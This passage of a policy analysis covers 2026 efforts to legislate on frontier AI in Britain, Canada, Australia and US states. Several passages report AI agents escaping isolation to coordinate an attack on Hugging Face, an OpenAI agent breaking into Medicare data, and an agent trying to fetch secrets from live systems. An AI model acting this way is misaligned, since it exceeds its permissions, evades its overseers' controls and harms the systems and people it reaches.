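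Sobel chose 13 November, and UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed his bill 12th of 28 for that day. MPs debate these bills from 9.30 a.m. to 2.30 p.m. and rarely get past the first few. The bills in sixth to tenth place were back on UK Parliament's list for 4 December, still awaiting a second reading, so the House almost certainly never reached Sobel's. Once time runs out, a bill can go through without debate, but a single objection stops it, and the government opposed this one. Sobel's bill was not on the December list, but he can name another date while the session lasts.

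Those two lists also show roughly how seldom backbench bills move. Of the 28 bills listed for 13 November, 15 were listed again three weeks later. Even if they had secured a debate, Sobel's supporters would have needed at least 100 MPs to vote to end it and move to a decision. By May, about 46 MPs had signed ControlAI's much milder statement.

Sobel probably did not expect the bill to pass. In an article for PoliticsHome before he introduced it, he called superintelligence an international security problem that needs an international solution, and said the bill was a way for Britain to start. But the bill gave politicians something definite to support. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer. They asked him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, to seek an international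 agreement in 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's statement, which 93 MPs and peers had signed by May. If mostly the same people signed the letter, a large majority of them were willing to go further than the statement.

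On the day Sobel spoke, the government replied that a ban was not the "right approach". Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, adds that it was considering narrower measures against risks to national security. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, had reported four days earlier that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems, so the narrower measures were not clearly a concession to Sobel. Sobel's plans were already public by then, however, and may have had some influence.

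### Amendments to the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was a more promising vehicle because ministers wanted it to pass. It updates Britain's 2018 security rules for critical services such as energy supply and extends them to more of those services' IT suppliers.

The Commons finished with the bill on 16 June, apparently without adopting the amendment on emergency shutdowns of data centres that Sobel and other MPs had backed. Peers then called for a similar "kill switch" while a Lords committee was examining the bill, Kelly (2026) reported on 7 September in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The objection in Kelly's headline is that British firms would still rely on foreign technology. A minister could turn off a data centre in Slough but not one in Virginia, even if British hospitals depended on both. Supporters can answer that the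 power would still be useful if a dangerous system were running in a British data centre. There is no sign that the Lords adopted the power either. In October an executive at the security firm Okta was still asking for kill switches to be considered for the bill.

Other peers wanted new or stronger institutions. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes three amendments from Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. These were in line with the interest in compulsory testing he had shown in the January debate. Lord Birt proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience that would replace the present patchwork of regulators and could recommend extending the rules beyond the 12 sectors they cover. Holmes supported Birt and proposed 48 amendments of his own. The government rejected the single regulator. Tarassenko's amendments do not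 seem to have succeeded, though ministers later took powers that partly overlap with what he proposed.

An incident in July probably changed their minds. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate, according to Mondaq, and some 700 of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them at the time. Miller, whose firm monitors AI agents, says in the commentary *Cyber security* that the attack is widely seen as the reason the bill now covers such agents. If so, it is an example of the kind of shock Ganghof described.

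Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced on 12 October that the government would look at strengthening the bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* lists among his aims the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and protection against loss of control over AI systems. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

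Part of that criticism was out of date within days, when the government proposed a new clause. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for refusal. If an energy company used a model, its developer might come under the law as a critical supplier. On this description, the clause would be binding and the closest Britain has come to keeping Labour's manifesto promise. It would still fall far short of that promise, because it would reach developers mainly through the essential services that use their models.

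Smith objects to the clause's breadth and timing. Ministers introduced it just before the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes, and Smith expected the debate that Monday to be the only real chance for scrutiny. MPs did discuss the AI provisions on 24 November, but the exchange tends to support Smith's complaint. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her with one.

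Miller thinks the clause is too weak. It lets the government gather information after an incident in which someone loses oversight or control of an AI agent, but companies would not have to report near misses. Miller's firm found one of its agents trying to fetch secrets from its live systems. The firm's defences stopped the agent, so there was no incident to report. Miller has a commercial interest in more monitoring, but the example is fair, since such warnings are most useful before any damage occurs. The two critics disagree less than they seem to, because a power can be very wide once it applies and still apply too rarely.

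The Lords passed the bill on 2 November. UK Parliament lists 7 December as the date for the Lords to consider the changes or objections that the Commons sent back. The AI clause is likely to survive because it came from the government, which has a majority in the Commons. A backbencher's amendment would have much less protection at this stage.

### Committee reports

Two committees supported the campaigners during the autumn. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, published its report on 14 September and called for a dedicated AI bill. Narayan had given evidence to it in February. The transcript in the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the members that day included Sir Desmond Swayne, a supporter of the data centre amendment. Onwurah attended as a guest.

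The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee followed on 18 November with a report that identified ten gaps and proposed a regulator to deal with them. The report seems to continue an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Three ministers, including Narayan, gave evidence to that inquiry in July (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

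Neither committee can introduce a bill or make the Commons vote on its recommendations. By convention the government replies in writing, normally within two months, so its replies were due in mid-November and mid-January 2027. It may accept a recommendation, reject it or promise to consider it. Committees are still harder to dismiss than a campaign group, because they take evidence in public from all sides and, in the Commons, most of their members usually belong to the governing party.

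Such bills, amendments and reports can also keep a proposal under discussion after ministers have rejected it. Holmes's first bill mainly proposed a new AI regulator, Birt's amendment proposed a similar body for cyber security, and the November report proposed a regulator again. The LabourList article suggested giving the job to the AI Security Institute. If ministers ever want a regulator, they will have several designs to choose from.

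Committee chairs also sit on the Liaison Committee, which questions the prime minister. Burnham first appeared before it on 30 November. When asked about AI, he gave the fullest answer so far to the calls for legislation.

### The government's case for international rules first

Burnham read out parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, with great uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He told the chairs that the world was at a tipping point. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that he also said attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, and that there had been more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He admitted that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the cabinet and was now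 very relieved that he had done so.

Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* sets out its four principles. Humans should stay in control of AI systems and be able to step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit from the technology. The AI Security Institute is to propose technical standards, and Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants such principles to come before a dedicated British bill.

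The government has good arguments for this order. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a British ban would not stop them. A Cabinet Office spokesperson made the same point in September, saying that the risks cross borders and no country can deal with them alone (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*). Britain also needs access to foreign models, partly to defend itself against attackers who use them. In the Lords debate in January, the minister argued that British security depends on being competitive in AI, and supported this with a list of investments, including more than £500 million for British start-ups (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

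Strict national rules could worsen access to AI models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures do not isolate the effect of AI laws, since Britain had delays without a frontier AI law. The difference of four percentage points is at most a hint of how far stricter rules might limit access.

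Critics reply that a national law and an international agreement do not compete. Sobel's bill contains both, and its supporters think other countries would take Britain more seriously if it had already acted at home. That is plausible but hard to test, while it is clearer that Britain could enact some of Burnham's own principles on its own. Incident reporting and independent checks are ordinary regulatory duties, and part of the industry is asking for something similar. IBTimes UK notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation in November that would include testing, auditing and independent evaluators.

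The critics' best evidence concerns the AI Security Institute, on which the government relies heavily. Browne points out that the institute can evaluate models only if companies agree. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and for a time the White House barred British testers from the newest American models. Access had resumed by 12 October after Narayan lobbied for it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Ministers could reply that diplomacy worked and that no Act of Parliament can overrule Washington, but the condition would at least give companies a reason to lobby the White House on Britain's behalf.

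Other opponents of Sobel's bill reject its premise. A commentary in UnHerd (2026) argued that humanity had survived plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs, so even superintelligence seemed unlikely to end it. This argument is weak because none of those disasters could plan or adapt to people's defences. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, took a more moderate position, calling for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence and saying he did not want a ban on innovation.

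Burnham's plan also has a serious problem, because the G20 works by consensus, which gives every member something close to a veto, and Donald Trump will still be president when its leaders meet in Manchester. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Burnham may have to settle for wording mild enough for Trump to sign, or go ahead with a smaller group of countries. G20 declarations are not legally binding, so even a strong compact would create duties for British developers only if Parliament then passed a law. Narayan has left room for ministers to act sooner. Asked in October whether domestic safeguards were futile without the United States, he called them "an important part of the toolkit" and said Britain would go further than its allies where public safety required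 it.

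## Canada and Australia: proposed AI laws that were dropped

Canada and Australia both came closer than Britain to a general AI law before their governments dropped the idea. Canadian ministers introduced a bill in June 2022, but it lapsed in January 2025 before the House of Commons had finished considering it. Australian ministers proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" in September 2024 and abandoned them 15 months later without publishing a bill. Both countries are federal and parliamentary, so the comparison is fairly close.

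Canada has since turned to bills on privacy and chatbots and is promoting an international safety body. In November 2026, Australia promised a binding law for frontier AI companies after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website.

### What the Canadian act required

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was Part 3 of Bill C-27, a government bill that would also have rewritten the privacy rules for business and created a tribunal to help enforce them. Under the original text, as described in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), anyone responsible for an AI system would first have had to work out whether it was "high-impact". If it was, they would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, check that their precautions worked, keep records, and tell the minister as soon as feasible if the system caused material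 harm or was likely to. Companies that offered or ran a high-impact system would also have had to publish a plain description of it.

The minister could have demanded a company's records, ordered an audit at the company's expense, and required the company to act on the results. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could have made the company stop using or offering it. Penalties would have ranged from fines to prison.

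The power to stop a system was stronger than anything in the newer American state laws, but the act was not written with frontier models in mind. It defined harm as injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual, and set no compute threshold. It also exempted federal institutions, and any product or service under the control of the defence minister or the intelligence agencies.

The act left later regulations to settle which systems were high-impact, what counted as material harm and who was qualified to carry out an audit. The cabinet would also have chosen when the duties began. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin described the act as an authorising framework that left most of the detail to the government. A reasonable argument for this approach is that ministers can update regulations as AI changes without passing another bill. But MPs had to vote on powers without knowing how far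 they would reach, and companies could not estimate what compliance would cost.

### Why the bill ran out of time

The missing detail became the main complaint about the act. According to the law firm McMillan, critics in the parliamentary debates thought it lacked substance. In March 2023 the government published a companion document to explain its intentions. The law firm Gowling WLG wrote that the document was meant to reassure the industry that the act would not trap people acting in good faith or discourage innovation. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) called it a marketing document that did not answer the fundamental criticisms, including the fear that the act was "nothing but a shell of a bill".

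Companies also worried about criminal liability. An MP on the committee that examined the bill said that people in the industry had expressed a great deal of unease about this liability and about the lack of detail (openparliament.ca). The two worries reinforced each other, because a criminal offence is more frightening when it is unclear which systems it covers.

The government then offered to rewrite much of the act. In a letter dated 28 November 2023, 17 months after the bill was introduced, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) wrote that he had told the committee on 26 September which changes he was considering, and that it had asked for drafts two days later. In October, the committee requested the full text of the privacy amendments but was willing to wait for the AI amendments until its hearings reached that part of the bill. So the AI act had to wait behind a long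 and disputed privacy reform because both were in the same bill.

The amendments would have made the act more relevant to frontier models. Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) shows that the amendments added general-purpose systems, including those that people might use in ways the developer had not foreseen. They also tied the definition of a high-impact system to its intended uses. These changes answered part of the criticism, but they meant the committee had to examine what was almost a new act.

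The committee had not finished its work when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation in January 2025 and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session, and unfinished government bills lapse with it. *AIDA*, a compliance checklist from KYE Protocol, records that this bill lapsed. An earlier version of the privacy reform had also lapsed when Parliament was dissolved for the 2021 election. Parliament can revive a lapsed bill in a new session, but an election came first, in April 2025. Trudeau's Liberal Party won it under Mark Carney, and the new government later brought back privacy reform without the AI act. That left developers of advanced AI with a voluntary code of conduct from 2023.

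### Privacy, chatbots and pricing

Carney's government set out its own approach in June 2026, in the last two weeks before Parliament's summer break. It released an AI strategy, introduced a privacy bill, and proposed to keep children under 16 off social media (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*).

The rules closest to AI safety are in Bill C-34, an online safety bill that ministers introduced on 10 June. Companies that run AI chatbots would have a duty to act "responsibly", paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reports. They would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content, and have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, self-harm or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the campaign group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effect would depend on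 how the details were worked out. Critics had said much the same about the 2022 act. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, reports that the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wants the government to go further and deal with chatbots that flatter their users.

The privacy bill followed on 15 June. *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (CP24, 2026) reports that it would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for children's data. The bill is numbered C-36 (Wallis, 2026, *Canada rewrites the rules on AI privacy with Bill C-36*).

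In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said that people in the industry feared AI could kill everyone. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, responded by pointing to the regulatory measures in the government's privacy legislation (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*). This was a weak answer because a privacy law can limit the personal data that companies train on but does little about a model that escapes its developer's control.

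A consultation on AI transparency, which ran from July to September, dealt more directly with AI safety. It covered tracking serious incidents and monitoring AI agents, among other topics. According to Torys' *Legal Landscape Of Artificial Intelligence In Canada* (2026), it is uncertain whether any rules will result.

Backbenchers have not filled the gap in legislation, and Canada does not seem to have a counterpart to Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill in Britain. In November 2026 Jenny Kwan, an MP from the left-wing New Democratic Party, introduced a bill to stop companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices (Western Standard, *NDP proposes ban on personalized pricing using consumer data*). Her party leader used the occasion to call for more regulation of technology companies in general, but the bill concerns the cost of living.

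### The hearings on superintelligence

Canadian parliamentarians have nevertheless heard the case for a binding AI safety law. ControlAI extended its one-to-one briefings to Canada and Germany, with one staff member in each country. By March 2026 the two had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in total, about half of them in the previous two months.

Miotti says this work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament on AI risk and superintelligence. Miotti and a colleague gave evidence, as did the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and the AI researcher David Krueger. Most of these witnesses want governments to stop or restrict the race to superintelligence, so ControlAI plausibly influenced whom the parliamentarians invited.

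It is harder to tell whether the hearings would have happened anyway. ControlAI's help with the British debates is on the official record, but its claim about Canada rests on its own account. Canada also had its own prominent advocate, Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal. The hearings do not appear to have led to a bill on superintelligence.

### A technology stability board

Ministers prefer to deal with the most dangerous models internationally. In mid-September 2026 Carney called for a "technology stability board" similar to the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, Solomon said the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do. He had discussed the idea with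 ministers from the G7 group of rich democracies and convened a meeting of G20 ministers on AI safety.

Like Burnham's Manchester Compact, such a board would need to be backed by national laws. The Financial Stability Board cannot fine a bank, and its recommendations take effect only when national authorities adopt them. Canada currently has no law that would require a developer to act on a technology board's test results.

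The politics are also difficult. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) quotes Donald Trump calling the danger from AI a hoax. Canada had pulled out of trade talks with the United States in August, so it was badly placed to change his mind. The European Commission has offered to work with Canada and Britain on testing and early warning. This could be the start of a board without the United States, though American developers would still have to give it access.

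Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a different plan, in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government to relax competition law so that AI companies could work together on safety. Gomez said that a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the standard and "pull up the ladder behind them". He also criticised people who put a number such as 10% on the risk of extinction, because the number is a guess that looks like a measurement. He is right that nobody can calculate such a figure, but that is no reason to think the risk is small. His complaint about Silicon Valley arguably supports public rules, since a parliament can consult Cohere as well as its larger rivals.

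By 3 December Solomon was calling the board urgent. Attackers had just broken into a federal export control system, affecting at least 4,600 people and organisations. But Karadeglija (2026) writes in *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent* that he did not answer directly when reporters asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical. Meanwhile, Canada's strategy gave C$50 million to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says* puts the country's investment in Bengio's work on safer AI at C$150 million.

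### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia's government published its proposals paper in September 2024, while the Canadian bill was still in committee. Organisations that developed or used AI in high-risk settings would have had to:

1. set up and publish a process that makes clear who is accountable for compliance;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. secure their systems and manage the quality and origin of their data;
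4. test models before use and monitor them afterwards;
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and step in;
6. tell people when they are dealing with AI, its decisions or its content;
7. give people a way to challenge decisions that affect them;
8. share information about models and data with other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. go through an assessment to certify that they comply.

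The paper proposed applying all ten guardrails to general-purpose models, whatever their use, because nobody can list in advance everything such a model might do. Ministers could have added the guardrails to existing laws, passed a framework law that amended those laws, or written a separate AI act. In February 2025 they were still consulting on how to define high risk and how to legislate, according to Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations* (2025).

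By then a Senate committee had chosen the most ambitious route, recommending in November 2024 a dedicated law for high-risk AI across the whole economy that would cover large language models such as ChatGPT (iTnews, *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*). McGrath and Reynolds, the committee's two members from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, disagreed. In their *Dissenting report*, they accepted that governing AI was one of the century's greatest policy challenges, but did not want regulation to infringe on the opportunities AI offered.

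The Labor government moved closer to the opposition's view. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises it on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had checked existing law for gaps. The government then dropped them in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?* says the plan replaced them with clearer versions of existing laws, more guidance for business, and an AI Safety Institute. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* adds that the institute received A$30 million and no statutory powers.

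### The campaign for an Australian law

The charity Good Ancestors, which works on severe risks, coordinates Australians for AI Safety, a coalition of experts and members of the public. Before the May 2025 election, the coalition published an open letter asking for an AI safety institute and an AI act with mandatory guardrails. Good Ancestors kept pressing for the institute after the election. In a cyber security submission to the Home Affairs department, Good Ancestors (2025) cited cases that Anthropic had reported the day before, including a large extortion operation that used Anthropic's coding tool. It argued that without an institute, Australia understood such risks less well than Britain did.

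The Australian government agreed to the request for an institute and rejected the request for a law in the same plan. Campaigners may have helped bring about the institute, though Australia had already promised other governments in 2024 that it would set one up. An institute was also much easier for ministers to concede than a law, because it imposed no duties on anyone.

The campaigners had allies on the Senate crossbench, the senators from outside the government and the main opposition. David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair of the committee that asked for an AI law, and the independent David Pocock was a member (Australian Cinematographers Society, *Senate report on adopting AI*, 2024). Labor has no majority in the Senate, so crossbenchers can often extract changes to a government bill, but in this case there was no bill to change. As veto player theory would predict, the power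 to block bills is of little use to people who dislike the current law. The Australian Government (2026) did not reply to the committee until 1 April 2026, about 16 months after its final report.

Crossbenchers can also introduce bills. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent in the lower house, introduced one that would require federal agencies to assess the risks of automated decisions and explain the decisions to the people affected (OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026)). The bill includes some of the old guardrails but covers only the government's use of AI.

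### From the July standards to the Medicare breach

Ministers had begun to change course again before anyone in Canberra knew about the OpenAI incident. On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI and a set of Australian Standards for AI (Gupta, 2026, *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules*). He compared AI with social media, where he thought governments had acted a decade too late, and argued that Australia had to set its terms before companies built their data centres.

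Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, traces the announcement to tensions within Labor. Some in the party wanted light regulation and legal exemptions to attract frontier AI companies, while others wanted to put "the whole thing in a box". Albanese stepped in just before the party's national conference. Early reports focused on subjects other than frontier safety. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) mentions copyright, education, jobs and energy.

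The breach made AI safety more prominent. On 18 June an OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August but told the government only on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). It wrote to a general email address that officials checked once a day. About a week earlier, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, but received no formal notice of the breach. After OpenAI's email, the agency responsible took four days to investigate and pass the news to Australia's cyber security authorities, HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports. A duty to report incidents would therefore have to specify whom to notify,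 and the government would have to be ready to receive the report.

The files contained no sensitive personal data, and Albanese called the direct effects minor. But the incident gave ministers a simple example of why a voluntary system was not enough. In early October they were consulting on standards for data centres' power and water use and for frontier model safety (International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026)).

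A joint parliamentary committee set up in August sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, and it wanted companies to let security agencies see new models early as a condition of training those models in Australia. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer had told the committee the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

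### What the government now proposes

On 10 November the government announced that it would write safety duties into law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six. Frontier AI companies that operate in Australia would have to:

- keep their systems secure throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
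- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- maintain and publish a safety framework;
- adapt when the standards change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. All six duties reflect recommendations in the joint committee's letter, so the government adopted this advice in four weeks, after leaving similar advice from the Senate inquiry unanswered for 16 months. But the committee may have had less independent influence than this suggests. A senator complained that the government had vetted the letter, according to The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026). If so, ministers may have known that they could accept it.

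The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. One is to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose staff bribe foreign officials. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

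None of this is law yet. The Insider reported in *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* that in September an assistant minister expected to introduce a bill by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027. In November, Information Age reported a slower timetable, with further details by the end of 2026 and a bill in 2027. Mayger (2026) reports in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the legislation is being written. Labor needs the support of either the Coalition or the Greens in the Senate. The Coalition welcomed the announcement but warned against stifling innovation, so the Senate may be less of an obstacle than usual.

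The joint committee's final report followed in late November, with 46 recommendations. It suggests giving independent evaluators the same kind of access to a company's systems as its employees have. Companies that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through other countries' safety institutes. This would spare them a separate inspection for each country, but Australia would depend on foreign institutes, which can lose access to models. British testers had lost access to American models for a time that autumn.

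The committee also wants to limit how regulators use what companies report. Regulators could not penalise a company based on its own mandatory report of a possible breach, but they could still investigate separately. Piper Alderman's second commentary, *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), notes that Pocock dissented on a different subject, wanting no changes to copyright law for three years.

### What provinces and states may regulate

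The Canadian act rested on the federal power over international and interprovincial trade. Provinces have mostly used their own powers over business to protect consumers. Since June 2026 Quebec has prohibited the commercial use of a person's identity or image without consent, a rule aimed at deepfakes. In July Manitoba followed with a law on prices that algorithms set for individual customers. Western Standard calls the law a ban, but Torys describes it as a duty of transparency. Ontario is considering a bill that would treat such pricing as an unfair practice.

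None of these measures concerns the safety of frontier models. A province could probably impose some duties on companies that sell AI services to its residents, but campaigners have focused more on the federal government.

Australian states can also legislate on AI, but their strongest influence over it comes from planning permission for data centres. The joint committee wants them to keep a role in this under a new national licence. Middleton notes that states have been competing for data centre investment, so they may hesitate to add conditions that neighbouring states do not impose. Two state inquiries into AI were under way in September 2026 (TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026)). With a federal law on its way, states have little reason to write their own rules for frontier developers.

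### Why the two proposals failed

The decisive cause in both countries was that ministers no longer wanted the law, which is normally enough to stop one in a parliamentary system. Timing ended the Canadian bill, but the Liberals never brought its AI part back after winning the next election. In Australia, timing was hardly an obstacle. Labor won the 2025 election with a large majority in the lower house and could have passed a guardrails law in the Senate with the Greens.

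The Canadian and Australian proposals were easier to drop because they covered companies throughout the economy. Most of these companies had nothing to do with frontier models, so the potential opponents included banks, employers and small firms. The November 2026 plan covers only a few companies, most of them foreign, but it leaves open many of the same questions as its predecessors.

| | Canada's AI act (2022) | Australia's guardrails (2024) | Australia's frontier plan (2026) |
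|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have duties | Companies with "high-impact" systems | Developers and users of AI in high-risk settings; developers of general-purpose models | "Frontier AI" companies |
| Outside checks | An audit if the minister suspected a breach | An assessment to certify compliance | Independent evaluation of models |
| Left undecided | Which systems were high-impact; what harm companies had to report | What counted as high risk; which kind of law to pass | Whether to use a compute threshold; deadlines for reports; size of penalties |
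| Stage reached | Committee in the first house | Consultation | Drafting |

A narrow law also leaves some people unprotected. The Australian plan would do nothing for people who lose a job or a loan because of a faulty algorithm, although both earlier proposals would have given them some protection.

American pressure probably mattered less than people often suppose. The Canadian bill lapsed two weeks before Trump took office, after more than two years of delays at home. Pressure may have discouraged Carney's government from reviving it, but ministers also had economic reasons. There are stronger hints of American influence in Australia, where the plan that dropped the guardrails also recorded an agreement to develop a technology deal with the United States. But Australia kept its social media ban for under-16s despite American anger, and it is now preparing an AI law while Trump campaigns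 against AI regulation. The technology law researcher Henry Fraser told TimesLIVE that the government either did not expect a backlash or had decided that voters' concerns mattered more.

### The case for relying on existing law

Ministers and industry had good reasons to doubt that a new act was necessary. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, the National AI Plan's chapter on risk, points out that most Australian law is technology-neutral. A bank that discriminates breaks the law whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. Regulators already know their sectors, and a Treasury review found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for any others. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor quoted by IDM, welcomed the plan's approach of identifying gaps in the law before filling them. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons noted that the plan reduced companies'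 compliance burden.

This approach can also produce binding rules. An amendment to Australia's privacy law requires organisations to be open about automated decisions from 10 December 2026.

The AI ethicist Rebecca Johnson answered in the same article that applying existing law to AI agents is like regulating drones with road rules, because it misses most of the risks. The Medicare breach supports her argument. Australian firms must disclose some cyber intrusions within 72 hours, but that duty falls on the victim, which in this case did not know about the breach. The federal police did not investigate because they had received no formal report of a crime, so no court has tested whether existing law covers an agent that breaks into a website without being told to.

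Supporters of the December 2025 plan can fairly reply that their method worked. The government had said it would not hesitate to intervene if existing law proved inadequate, and within a year it had found a gap and proposed a law to fill it. But it found the gap through an actual breach, which OpenAI noticed two months late and reported a month after that, and it was luck that the files contained only statistics.

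## US states: frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but California enacted one in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Canadian provinces and Australian states, by contrast, have mostly left the regulation of frontier developers to their national governments. The three US laws share most of their wording and descend from SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

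The governors of California and New York disagreed with legislators of their own party, and the resulting laws are closer to the governors' wishes than to the first drafts. Tsebelis's absorption rule would predict easy agreement, because Democrats held both chambers and the governorship in all three states.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing to train, as well as some fine-tuned versions. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used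 to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model covered, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that such rules should be left to the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener made some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed a softer one by 48 to 16. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

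The bill was unusually strict even by international standards. Experts told CSIS that committed European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also commissioned an expert report. It came out in June 2025 and favoured transparency, outside testing of models and protection for whistleblowers. The report gave Wiener a fair idea of what Newsom might sign.

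### SB 53: disclosure instead of control

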